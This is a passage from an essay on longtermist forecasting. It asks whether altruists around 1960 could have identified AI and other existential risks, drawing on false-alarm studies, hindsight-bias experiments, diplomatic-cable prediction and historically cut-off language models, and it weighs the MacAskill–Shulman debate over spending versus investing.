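A movement might do worse than a lone author at the next stage, when a committee has to shorten the list. The Union of International Associations' *Encyclopedia of World Problems* describes a study that the US National Science Foundation prepared for the president in 1977. The staff started with 1,000 problems and cut them to 100, then 50, then 20. They sent the president six, with no further mention of the other 994.

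The Club of Rome, a group of scientists, officials and businesspeople that first met in 1968, may have been the closest thing to a longtermist movement in the period. Its members had money and contacts, and they worried about what would happen to all of humanity over many decades. One of them, Hasan Özbekhan, listed at least 49 critical problems, including people's failure to understand the problems themselves, and wanted to study how they fed into one another. According to Futures Garden's *Continuous Critical Problems*, the club's executive committee read his proposal but instead funded a computer model by Dennis Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

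The result was *The Limits to Growth* (1972), about population, food, pollution and natural resources, which sold millions of copies. So an organised group with long horizons did exist, and it put most of its public effort into resources and the environment. People still dispute whether this was a mistake, but Shulman's argument would have led us to hope for a different choice. The club's preferred research method, modelling, largely determined what it studied. A model needs quantities, and in 1970 there were figures for steel and wheat but none for the goals of machines that nobody had built yet.

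### Were past warnings mostly false?

MacAskill gave another reason to doubt that people pick the right danger. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* he suggested that people often overestimate the dangers of new technology, citing nuclear power, genetically modified crops, bicycles, trains, many modern drugs and the manure from horse-drawn carts. He admitted in a footnote that these were only anecdotes and said he would love to see a thorough investigation of how often people overreact and underreact.

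About half of that investigation already existed. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, looked for cases in which governments had acted against a danger that didn't exist. They searched the literature and interviewed experts, and collected 88 alleged false alarms. They checked each one against the conclusions of international scientific panels, using national bodies if there was no international review and journal articles if there was neither.

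They counted a case as a false alarm only if it met two conditions. Regulators had to have taken measures against the suspected risk, and later evidence had to show with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk was absent. Four cases passed. The European Environment Agency published an updated account in 2013, in which Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, classify all 88:

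| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Scientists haven't settled it | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The measles vaccine and autism |
| The activity had other risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were swine flu in 1976, a disease of American maize, and the supposed danger to consumers from irradiated food. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with real dangers that people ignored, and that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precautions.

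These 88 cases are weak evidence for that conclusion because they are the ones critics of regulation chose to complain about, and most came from a few books. Finding only four real false alarms among them shows something about the critics but very little about how often warnings are false. The list also omits most fears that faded before anyone regulated anything, which may be why trains and bicycles are missing.

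The definition also leaves out many alarms that an altruist would call false. Large studies found no link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, but that scare doesn't count because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Nuclear power doesn't count, partly because reactors are expensive and produce waste. Those are good reasons to hesitate to build them, but they don't show that the public judged the risk of accidents correctly. If every unsettled case and every unregulated one proved groundless, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 47, more than half the total.

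In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) argues that the team labelled highly uncertain risks as real without any demonstrated harm, for example by treating a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as true values or a statistical association as a cause. Hansen and Tickner list monosodium glutamate, the flavour enhancer, as a real risk, though most food safety agencies consider it harmless in normal amounts. Cox seems to have a point, so even 47 might be too low.

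The study doesn't provide the rate of false alarms that MacAskill wanted, but it does show that confident stories about silly old fears should be checked. Two of his six anecdotes, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, are among the 88, and the researchers accepted neither as a false alarm.

### Why warnings of extinction are different

Even a perfect record of health scares would be a poor guide to warnings of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record an extinction warning that came true. Every past prediction of extinction by a certain date has failed, but anyone alive to check would see the same record whether the danger had been large or small.

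Platt reported estimates that, with one nuclear confrontation after another, humanity's "half-life" might be only 10 to 20 years. Twenty years later the Cold War was ending. Humanity would have had an even chance of surviving those 20 years if the half-life was 20 years, and a one in four chance if it was 10. Our survival is some evidence that the estimates were too gloomy, but not enough to class them as a false alarm like saccharin.

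Regulators acted on saccharin because it gave rats bladder cancer. Warnings of extinction usually start from weaker evidence than that. In 1910 astronomers detected a poisonous gas in the tail of Halley's comet, and newspapers reported a French astronomer's suggestion that it might end all life when the Earth passed through the tail. This danger was third on the list in Wells's lecture eight years earlier. In 1969 a physicist warned in *Nature* that "polywater", an apparently new form of water, might convert the oceans into itself and make the Earth as dead as Venus. Polywater turned out to be ordinary water with impurities.

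Checking such alarms can take little work, though. In 1942 Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and within weeks Hans Bethe's calculations had persuaded most of his colleagues that it was practically impossible. A movement that consulted a physicist could have ruled out many dangers this way, but it couldn't have settled the question of thinking machines so quickly.

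The two kinds of error, false alarms and missed dangers, also differ more in how much harm they do. In *Mischaracterizing Uncertainty in Environmental-Health Sciences*, Shrader-Frechette accepts guarding mainly against false claims of harm in pure science, but treats research that affects people's welfare differently. If missing a danger could end humanity, we should tolerate many false alarms to avoid it.

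Even so, false alarms can do damage. In early 1976 a new strain of flu infected twelve soldiers in New Jersey and killed one. It resembled the virus of 1918 and fitted three popular theories about when the next epidemic was due. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country, and 40 million people got the vaccine. The epidemic never came. By December doctors had reported 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people. Hansen and Tickner still think the decision may have been right on the evidence of the time, since an epidemic could have killed millions. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. That might have avoided most of the harm, but by most accounts the committee never properly discussed it.

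### How much to trust an expert's worry

We can treat an expert's worry like a positive result from a medical test. How much a positive result means depends on how common the disease is as well as how good the test is. Greiner (2023) used the same comparison for regulators' decisions in a Berlin talk, *Regulatorisch falsch positive Entscheidungen*.

Suppose an altruist has a list of 100 dangers, of which 5 are serious, and that experts worry about 80% of the serious ones and 20% of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented. The experts will worry about 4 serious dangers and 19 harmless ones, so the chance that any one of these 23 is serious is

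4 / (4 + 19) ≈ 17%

This is much better than the 5% she started with, and better than the 1 in 77 for the dangers that don't worry experts. But if she devotes her life to one of the 23, she will probably have chosen a harmless one. Even though she has found AI in this example and consulted good experts, she is still unlikely to choose it. So MacAskill still has reason to doubt, even if Shulman is right about everything she could have read.

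A second round of checking would help a lot. If she takes the 23 to a new set of equally reliable experts, they will worry about 3.2 of the serious dangers and 3.8 of the harmless ones on average, so the chance that a danger they worry about is serious rises to 46%. After a third round it is 77%. But each round loses a fifth of the serious dangers still on the list. Four cuts, as many as the National Science Foundation's staff made, would lose more than half of them. The new experts also have to judge independently. In 1955 most people who could assess a thinking machine knew each other, so a second opinion would have helped less than it does here.

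### Dividing the effort

A lone altruist usually has one career and must pick one danger. A movement can spread its money, and whether it should depends on how quickly the returns to extra spending diminish. If doubling the money always doubles the good done, spreading it equally over the 23 dangers has the same expected value as putting it all on one, because an expected 17% goes to the 4 serious dangers either way. But the first researchers in a field usually achieve more than the hundredth, which favors spreading the money. If the good done grows with the square root of the money, for example, a budget of 1 does an expected 0.17 units of good when spent on a single danger and 4 × √(1/23), or 0.83, when divided equally among all 23.

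Twenty-three tiny projects might all be too small to work, however. MacAskill expects most work to have fixed costs, so that the first few pounds achieve nothing. A real movement would therefore have dropped the least likely dangers and given more to the likelier ones. If each doubling of the money spent on a danger does the same amount of good, the best share for each danger is proportional to the chance that it is serious and that money can reduce it. Here is how a movement in 1960 might have applied that rule to five dangers with equal stakes, again with invented chances:

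| Danger | Chance | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 80% | 40% |
| Germ warfare | 40% | 20% |
| Permanent dictatorship | 40% | 20% |
| Thinking machines | 20% | 10% |
| Exhausted resources | 20% | 10% |

This is roughly the portfolio that the commenter predicted. The movement spends a tenth of its money on AI, even though nobody in it has figured out that AI is the danger to work on. MacAskill's question makes the most sense for one person choosing a career. For a movement, we should ask how much it would have spent on AI. By this reckoning, a movement that thought work on AI was only a quarter as likely to prove worthwhile as work on nuclear war would still have funded some AI research.

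The shares also depend on what others are spending. Suppose other people already spend ten times the movement's whole budget on preventing nuclear war and nothing on the other four dangers. Then the movement should leave nuclear war to them, and the share for thinking machines rises from 10% to 17%. In 1960 governments were spending enormous sums on nuclear weapons, but most of the money went on building them. To judge how much work was already being done to prevent a nuclear war, a donor would have had to find out how few people were paid to do it.

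## Hindsight in the person judging

Anyone who asks what an altruist of 1960 could have foreseen already knows that computers became very capable and that polywater was only dirty water. This knowledge distorts our judgment in two ways. It raises the probability we think people at the time should have assigned to a danger. We also know where to look for early warnings, so we find the talk in which Turing worried about machines and overlook talks in which people worried about other things.

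Psychologists call the general tendency hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff, who did the first experiments on it, recalls in *Hindsight bias* that Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 history of the attack on Pearl Harbor strongly influenced him. Wohlstetter wrote that "after the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Before the attack, the signals that people later blamed the American naval commander for missing were buried among many irrelevant ones.

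### Judging a war once you know who won

Fischhoff published his experiments in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted them as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003). He gave Israeli students a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a last sentence that presented one of the outcomes as what had really happened, which for three of the groups was false. Everyone then estimated, from the evidence in the passage, how likely each outcome had been. These are the average answers from one set of students:

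| Outcome | Students told nothing | Students told that this happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff repeated this with a riot and two psychiatric cases. In all 24 comparisons, people judged an outcome more likely when told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Being told roughly doubled the odds they gave it. The effect was largest for unlikely outcomes, which is a problem for our question because most of the dangers we ask about seemed unlikely at the time.

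The outcome also changed which facts the students thought were important. One sentence in the passage said that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won rated its relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. Historians who know that AI matters could easily see more relevance in a stray remark about machines for the same reason.

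Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped. When Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they hadn't known the outcome, they still rated it 9.2 points more likely than students who hadn't been told it. When he asked others to guess what the uninformed students had said, the difference was 8.7 points. We make a very similar guess when we say what someone in 1955 would have thought.

Fischhoff admits that some of the change could be reasonable. If you learn that the Gurkhas won, you have learned something about how strong they were. Similarly, the progress of computers since 1955 is a good reason to think that the danger from machines was greater than most people then believed, but no reason to think that they should have believed it was greater.

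### A flood in Duluth

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how people weigh the cost of a precaution against the probability and cost of a disaster, a judgement much like a longtermist's. They played 76 Stanford students recordings about a new drawbridge in Duluth. In winter, ice or debris might catch under the bridge and flood the riverbank unless the city paid an operator $100,000 a year to raise the bridge. A flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth the money if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

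Some students heard this as a planning hearing, and 24% of them chose to hire the operator. Others heard almost the same evidence presented as a trial, set after the city had saved money by not hiring the operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. When asked whether the city should have hired the operator given what it knew beforehand, 57% of this group said yes.

The judge also warned half of the students at the trial that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways things could have gone differently. This made no real difference: 56% of those who heard the warning blamed the city, compared with 58% of those who didn't.

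Each group had only about 25 students, and a trial, unlike a planning meeting, invites people to assign blame. Kamin and Rachlinski also point out that the students at the hearing may have been the ones who were wrong, because people may underrate disasters that haven't happened yet. If so, people in 1955 may have been too relaxed about thinking machines even on the evidence they had. That would be a fair criticism of them, but it wouldn't show that an altruist of the time would have done better.

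### How big is the bias?

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, which means that a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't. In an earlier review of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (1991), Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found a correlation of 0.17, or about 0.35 standard deviations, and called the effect small. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was weaker for real events and case histories than for trivia questions, so historians may be a little less biased than the average suggests.

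They also found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. Kamin and Rachlinski list methods that other researchers had tried without success, including telling people about the bias, urging them to try harder and rewarding them for unbiased answers. Making people write down reasons why something else might have happened has sometimes helped, but it may backfire if the list is too long. According to *Metacognitive Experiences and Human Judgment*, the size of the bias depends on how easily other outcomes come to mind, so someone who struggles to think of a tenth alternative may decide that the real outcome was inevitable.

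Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment, in which students tried to ignore the outcome, have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, replicated the effect with 890 people. Its average size was 0.60 standard deviations, according to *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no reliable difference among 431 Brazilians, and their pooled estimate across all comparisons was only 0.12. (FORRT lists another failure, from 2024, but its title and wording are so similar that it may be an earlier version of the same study.) The bias is probably real, because many other studies have found it, but we shouldn't assume that it is always 10.8 points.

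We can still use Fischhoff's figures for a rough correction. Suppose you think a well-read altruist in 1955 had an even chance of taking the danger from machines seriously. If hindsight has doubled the odds in your mind, the true chance is 33%. If it has multiplied them by 3.5, the most that Fischhoff found for any outcome, the true chance is 22%. These modest corrections can change "probably" to "probably not", but they don't show that nobody could have known about the danger, since people discussed it in *Science*.

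The correction assumes that our situation resembles the students', though, and it differs in one way. They thought they knew how the war had ended, but nobody knows yet whether AI or engineered plagues will destroy us. We know only that many serious people now worry about them. If AI turns out to be safe, today's collections of early warnings will be lists of people who worried about a danger that wasn't real, as the first people to worry about polywater did.

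Hindsight can also make an old fear look sillier than it was. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Months later, if people believed an event hadn't happened, they remembered giving it a lower probability than they really had. There was no nuclear war in the 1960s, so we probably underrate how reasonable it was to expect one. An altruist who spent her career trying to prevent nuclear war may look less wise to us than she was.

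### Two million diplomatic cables

The students in these experiments were given a short passage or a half-hour recording, with the facts already chosen for them. A person living in 1955 had to pick out what mattered from everything else going on. The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in 1965 that this is impossible even in principle, because an event's importance depends on what comes after it. He imagined an ideal chronicler who knows everything that has happened so far. On 14 July 1789 this chronicler would know every detail of the storming of the Bastille but could not know its later significance.

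In *Predicting history* (2019), Risi, Sharma and colleagues tested Danto's idea on 1,952,029 cables sent between the US State Department and its posts abroad from 1973 to 1979. Government historians later selected 1,723 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, for the official published record of American foreign policy.

To estimate how important each cable had seemed at the time, the team scored how its author had marked it, for example as secret or as needing the attention of the president or the secretary of state. As a rough version of Danto's chronicler, they also trained a computer model on the cables of 1973 to 1978, including their subjects and which ones historians had chosen. They then tested how well it could pick out the historic cables of 1979. Historians had chosen 168 of the roughly 320,000 cables from that year.

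| | Authors' markings | Computer model |
|---|---|---|
| Cables picked as historic | 770 | 200 |
| Picks that historians also chose | 17 | 27 |
| Historians' choices missed | 151 | 141 |

Both methods did far better than chance. A random cable from 1979 had about a 1 in 1,900 chance of being one of the historians' choices. The chance was 1 in 45 for cables picked by their markings and about 1 in 7 for cables picked by the model. But the markings missed 90% of the historians' choices, and the model missed 84%.

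People at the time did notice the big, obvious events. Of the ten cables with the highest scores for their markings, eight concerned events such as the revolution in Iran and the Vietnamese invasion of Cambodia. The model badly missed a brief, unclassified message about a review of the department's policy against hiring gay people. Historians now see the message as part of an important story, but nothing else like it appears in the published volumes for those years, so the model had no basis for picking it. New kinds of danger are easy to miss for the same reason. Someone who had learned from past disasters which reports to take seriously would have watched for armies and epidemics, and would probably have skipped an article on checkers programs.

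MacAskill wrote in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* that people have a poor record of judging the importance of historical developments. The cables support him, though less strongly than the table suggests. A diplomat who marks a message urgent isn't predicting what historians will say about it. The historians also couldn't read every cable, and they had no reason to print ten about the same negotiation. Of the model's 200 picks, 173 were wrong, but 83 of those were about the same subjects as its right ones. An altruist only needs to find the right subject, and by that standard 110 of the 200 picks were good.

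Her chances also depend heavily on how much she has to sift through. Risi and colleagues used a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a method finds most of the important cables and picks few unimportant ones. The cable writers' markings scored 0.86 when the sample had one unimportant cable for every important one, 0.33 when it had 50, and 0.05 for the whole collection. So people in 1960 could plausibly have recognised what mattered if given a list of several dozen dangers, but it is much less plausible that they would have picked it out of the newspapers.

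### Looking for warnings without cheating

Suppose, with invented numbers, that serious writers in the 1950s warned of 60 different dangers and that 6 of them are on our list today. A historian who looks up only those 6 will find an early warning about each and conclude that people then could see what was coming. A historian who collects every warning will find that only one in ten was about something we still fear. An altruist in the 1950s would have faced all 60 warnings, without today's list to pick out the 6. Ferguson's rule of considering only possibilities that people recorded at the time doesn't help here, because all 60 were recorded.

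The obvious remedy is for the historian to write down, before she starts, which years and libraries she will search, what counts as a warning, and which dangers she will look for, including some that nobody fears any more. Then she reports everything she finds. Medical researchers similarly register trials in advance so that they can't choose afterwards which results to count.

But whoever writes the rule already knows the answer. A search for "artificial intelligence" in texts from 1950 will find almost nothing, because computer scientists hadn't adopted the phrase yet, while a search for "electronic brain" will find plenty. Knowing which words to try takes some hindsight, and a historian who keeps adding terms until the search finds Turing is still letting hindsight shape the rule.

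This is why the lists of dangers that von Neumann and Platt made are better evidence than a collection of quotations about machines. They had to choose what to include without knowing what we would worry about, and both left out a machine takeover. (Somebody still had to choose which lists to read, of course.)

Another remedy is to draw texts at random from a period's libraries and count how many mention the danger. This would estimate the share of sources from which a reader could have learned of it, which nobody has measured. But a precise estimate takes a lot of reading. If 3 texts out of 3,000 mention thinking machines as a threat, the best estimate is 1 in 1,000, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 340. If none of them do, we can say only that the share is probably below 1 in 1,000. A simple random sample also gives a pamphlet with twenty readers the same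 weight as an article in *Life*, so it would be better to draw texts in proportion to their circulation where that is known.

We could also ask people to rate old warnings without telling them which came true. We would mix real dangers with false alarms, remove the names and dates, and ask which warnings deserved money. If the raters do well, the warnings contained something a careful reader could have noticed. Lawyers have considered splitting trials for a similar reason, so that the jury decides whether the defendant was careful before it learns of any harm. Kamin and Rachlinski doubt that anyone could keep the jury from working out that an accident had happened, since there would otherwise be no trial. Our raters could also work out some outcomes, because someone who uses a chatbot at work would recognize a warning about thinking machines however we edited it.

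Fischhoff avoided this problem by choosing obscure events. An experimenter could do the same by using warnings about forgotten food dyes and industrial solvents. This would test whether people can generally separate good warnings from bad ones, but not whether they could have done so with AI.

Some people judged the old warnings at the time, so hindsight could not affect their judgements. Samuel, for example, told the readers of *Science* in 1960 that Wiener was wrong about machines. Book reviews, referees' reports and rejected grant applications contain many more such judgements, though they suffer from professional jealousy and carelessness.

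Risi and colleagues describe an ideal test in which one team of experts rates the importance of events as they happen, and another team rates the same events by the same rules decades later. Anyone could start this test now with today's warnings, but the results would take decades.

### Language models that stop in 1913

A language model might make a better blind rater than a person. Ordinary chatbots are unsuitable because their training data covers what happened afterwards, and telling one to pretend that it is 1913 doesn't remove that information. Several groups have therefore trained language models only on text from before a fixed date. To address a similar problem in economics, He, Lv and colleagues train models on text in date order, so that a model can't appear to predict share prices that were already in its training data.

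Researchers at the University of Zurich are making a family of historical models called Ranke-4B. daily.dev gives their size as 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and their cut-off dates as 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. The project's description on SourceForge's *History LLMs* calls them "aggregate witnesses" to the writing of their time. *Pretraining Language Models on Historical Text* (2026) describes another model, TypewriterLM, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained only on English text from before 1913.

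The largest such model so far seems to be talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and learned from text published before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to talkie. If a model gives the next piece of text a chance of 1 in 8, that text carries 3 bits of surprise, because 8 is 2 × 2 × 2. Surprise per unit of text length rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

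Some of that rise may have nothing to do with foresight. The word "Sputnik" would account for part of talkie's surprise score on a description of the first satellite, even if the idea of a satellite didn't raise it. The method could still be useful if we described a machine takeover, a germ that kills everyone and an invasion from Mars in the plainest words of the period, and checked which description a model scored as least surprising. We could also ask a model a thousand times what might end the human race and count the answers, or show it two anonymous warnings and ask which is more convincing. If it mentions machines only after three broad hints, that is some evidence that few writers of its time had that danger in mind.

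A more ambitious test would show whether people could have worked out a danger that nobody had described. Levine and colleagues mention a question from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Similarly, we might give a model everything published by 1955 and ask how a nuclear war could harm neutral countries. If its answer included smoke, that would be strong evidence that the necessary facts were already in print.

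If it failed, we would learn almost nothing, because today's historical models aren't very capable. Levine and colleagues tested whether models trained on old text could learn computer programming from a few examples, and the only programs the models got right were one line long or slight changes to the examples. Poor scans also limit these models. In the same team's experiments, models learned only 30% as efficiently from text produced by ordinary scanning software as from text that people had typed out.

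A success might also be false, because later facts can leak in through misdated books and modern introductions to old ones. Despite its makers' filters, talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. One of Ranke-4B's developers wrote on Hacker News (2025) that his team drops texts of doubtful date, uses the latest date when a text has several, and checks the model during training for information from after the cut-off. These steps should catch most leaks, but a single modern preface to *Erewhon* that mentions AI could spoil the experiment we care about without affecting any general check.

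Training can also give talkie modern habits. Levine and colleagues used a current AI model, Claude, to grade talkie's answers while training it to hold a conversation, and an earlier version emerged from this process answering in numbered lists. Talkie's answers also don't consistently reflect one point in time. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that talkie sometimes names Herbert Hoover as the current president and sometimes James Buchanan, who left office in 1861.

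Even a perfect model would be limited evidence of what earlier generations could have foreseen. The text that talkie learned from would fill about two million books, far more than any movement could have read, so an idea it produces was conceivable but not necessarily accessible to people at the time. That text also includes only what survived in print.

The cut-off dates are the most awkward limit for this dispute. MacAskill and Shulman disagree mostly about the 1950s to the 1970s, but Ranke-4B's latest cut-off is 1946. Levine and colleagues stopped at 1930 because later works may still be in copyright in the United States, and many books and magazines from 1955 will stay in copyright there until 2051.

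## Whether growing knowledge is a reason to wait

What people could have known in 1960 matters to a donor today only as one point on a trend, and MacAskill thinks the trend is a reason for most altruists to invest their money instead of spending it. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Comparable people have become more influential over time, mainly because their knowledge and opportunities have grown.
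- Knowledge and opportunities will keep growing.
- So we should expect the people to whom we can pass resources to be more influential than we are.

MacAskill lists some things that later people might know and we don't. We can't say how big a disaster would have to be to kill everyone, or how likely civilisation would be to recover from one that didn't. We are bad at forecasting more than a few years ahead. Philosophers have no good account of how to act when unsure which moral theory is right, or of how to compare infinite amounts of value. Progress on any of these could change which cause deserves the money.

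MacAskill doesn't think growing knowledge is a reason never to spend anything, even though somebody later will always know more. Understanding can't keep improving at the same pace, and he says the pace may already have been slowing for fifty years. Each generation that waits also leaves less of the future to improve, so at some point the loss from waiting exceeds the gain.

Whether earlier generations could have foreseen later risks matters to the claim that influence has been rising. An altruist's influence is roughly the chance that she spends a unit of money well, multiplied by the good it does if she succeeds. If nobody in 1960 could have found the danger from AI or germ weapons, an altruist in 1960 had almost no chance of spending well on either, and our chance is far higher. But by 1960 Wiener had explained in *Science* how people might lose control of machines, and Rosebury's book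 on germ warfare had been in print for eleven years. She would have had trouble ranking the dangers and might have picked the wrong one, but her chance was well above zero. Our greater knowledge may give us a chance five or fifty times hers, an advantage small enough for other changes since 1960 to cancel.

(The lead over someone in 1600 is much bigger. But a donor who is deciding whether to leave money to people in 2090 should care more about the last sixty years of the trend than about the first three hundred.)

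### Crowding

Shulman's main objection is that fields have grown along with knowledge, so an extra unit of resources does less good, an effect called *crowding*. He gave the example of smallpox eradication, which did far more good for the money than the global health work funded today, when the field is more crowded. Similarly, he thought that founding a field such as AI safety or population ethics does much more good per person than making it 1% bigger later.

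He also compared altruism to investing, where some assets have unusually high returns, but only until most investors agree that they are valuable and can buy them. If the comparison holds, an altruist benefits from knowing something before other people do, because by the time everyone understands a danger, governments and foundations are already paying to reduce it. The general growth of knowledge would then help her much less than MacAskill's argument assumes.

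Smallpox is a fairly weak example of this. The disease was unusually easy to eradicate, since it had no animal hosts, its rash was easy to recognise and one cheap vaccination protected people for years. The World Health Organization had started a campaign against malaria in 1955, when global health was just as uncrowded, and it gave up on worldwide eradication in 1969. A donor in 1960 who knew only that few others funded such work could easily have backed the malaria campaign instead. AI safety and population ethics are better examples, because Shulman compares each field at two sizes.

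Some invented numbers show how crowding and foresight trade off. Suppose that each doubling of a field does the same amount of good, so that the value of one more person is inversely proportional to the number already there. If 5 people would have been working on a danger in 1960 and 500 work on it today, an extra person was worth 100 times as much in 1960, provided she did something sensible. Suppose also that an altruist today has a 40% chance of spending well. Her counterpart's influence then depends on the counterpart's own chance:

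| Chance of spending well in 1960 | Influence in 1960 compared with today |
|---|---|
| 10% | 25 times as much |
| 1% | 2.5 times as much |
| 0.4% | The same |
| 0.1% | A quarter as much |

So if crowding is this strong, people in 1960 had less influence than we do only if they had almost no chance of foreseeing later risks. A 0.1% chance seems too low for someone who was deliberately looking for threats to humanity, even after correcting for hindsight.

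The factor of 100 is much easier to dispute. It depends on the first five people in a field having plenty of useful things to do, and in 1960 a specialist in AI safety had almost nothing to test her ideas on. If the lack of tools cut the value of good work by nine-tenths, people in 1960 would have needed a 4% chance to match us. For AI alone, it is hard to say whether they met that threshold. The case for early work on germ weapons is clear, because a treaty was needed and hardly anyone was available to write it.

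### Population and pre-emption

Shulman gave two more reasons to expect influence to fall over time. The first is that if humanity spreads through the galaxy and becomes billions of times more numerous, each person will have a tiny share of the total resources. Unless that era is also billions of times more likely to settle how the future goes, an altruist living then will have far less influence than one living now.

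This is a strong reason to think that people living before space settlement are unusually influential, but it gives little reason to single out 1960. The world had about 3 billion people then and has a little over 8 billion now, less than three times as many, so the case for 1960 has to rest almost entirely on crowding.

The other reason is *pre-emption*. Extinction or a permanent regime would settle the long-run future, leaving nothing to influence. Suppose the chance of this is 1 in 1,000 every year. The future then has a 37% chance of still being open after 1,000 years, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance after 10,000. Nobody can count on influencing the world a million years from now, because by then either something will have settled the matter or the yearly chance will have become extremely small. Decisive moments should therefore come fairly early, but not before people can destroy themselves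 or make a regime permanent, which nobody in the Stone Age could do.

Shulman called 1960 plausibly a much better time than ours for one more altruist to do direct work. He meant better in expectation rather than in hindsight, since nobody in 1960 knew how soon AI would arrive or whether some government would build a doomsday device. He was thinking of work to found the relevant fields, and he thought building a good altruistic movement would have been better still.

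MacAskill called these powerful arguments and said he should have included them in his post. But he replied that if people have no idea how to improve the long-run future, their influence is zero, however few of them there are. He imagined that we might do no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts until we had computers the size of solar systems, in which case the most influential people would live when the population was very large. His logic is valid and applies to people in 1600, who knew nothing about extinction, but not to people in 1960, who knew something about it.

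He also pointed out that since there have been neglected fields in the past, there will probably be more after AI safety, and someone who saves can found the next one instead of joining an established one. He suggested that concern for the distant future might die out within 150 years. Any money that survived would then face very little competition, and this possibility could be valuable enough to justify saving even if it is unlikely.

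Shulman agreed that a collapse in other people's giving is a good reason to save, but he had smaller accidents in mind, such as one very large donor losing interest. A disaster big enough to end all concern for the future would probably destroy the savings too.

### Is there a trend to extend?

MacAskill's argument also requires that we can say what has been rising. In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) doubts that we can, because the definition of influentialness leaves too much unspecified.

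The first difficulty is ignorance. MacAskill's definition requires us to judge past options by our own probabilities. By that standard, someone in 1960 *could* have done a great deal of good by writing down the right ideas about AI. Her ignorance made her less likely to choose that option, but it didn't make the option any worse. The same is true of bad morals. Mogensen suggests a fix: ask what a person would have done if she had tried to do the most good, using her beliefs to predict her choice and ours to judge the result. This works well, and most people in the 2019 exchange seem to have been thinking this way.

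The line between direct spending and investing is harder to draw. Recruiting altruists counts as investing, but MacAskill treats shaping values through religious institutions as a possible direct opportunity in 1600. Mogensen can't find a principle that explains the difference. The obvious definition of investing, giving up a benefit now for one later, would make everything a longtermist does investing, leaving no choice between spending and investing.

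Suppose a donor in 1960 had paid for a small university department to study threats to humanity. Its research would have been direct work, while any teaching that persuaded students to care about future generations would have been investing. Founding a field always involves some of each. So Shulman and MacAskill could agree about every consequence of the department and still disagree about whether 1960 was more influential than today.

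Mogensen's last objection is that a rising trend in influence does not by itself favor saving. A donor needs to know how much good spending does compared with investing. Suppose the good done by each has grown every century, but the two have always been equal. Influence has then been rising all along, and the donor still has no reason to prefer saving.

That case is possible, but it needs unusual conditions. Invested money does good only when somebody spends it. If influence will have doubled by then, saving is better than spending now, unless the fund can be expected to lose half its value in the meantime. Such a loss would be unusual over a few peaceful decades, but it may not be over several centuries of war, inflation, taxes and dishonest trustees. So Mogensen is right that a rising trend isn't enough to justify saving, but MacAskill needs to add a claim about how well funds survive,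 not a new definition.

Another of Mogensen's points is less convincing. MacAskill also argues that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if we were among the most influential people who will ever live. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance that a random one of them is among the top million is one in a million trillion. Mogensen applies the same reasoning to the inductive argument, which says that we are more influential than everyone before us. At least 100 billion people have already lived, so that should look unlikely too. But if influence rises steadily, every generation is the most influential so far, and there is no coincidence to explain. Mogensen objects more convincingly that MacAskill compares past dates with today but hardly ever with each other. Those comparisons would come out the same if influence had been flat for most of history and had jumped recently,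 and a single jump is much weaker evidence that influence will keep rising.

### Whose morals improve

MacAskill expects both moral and scientific progress to continue, and he hopes our descendants will look back on us as we look back on medieval people. A donor who shares this hope should be happy to leave money to heirs who disagree with her, because there is a good chance they have found one of her mistakes.

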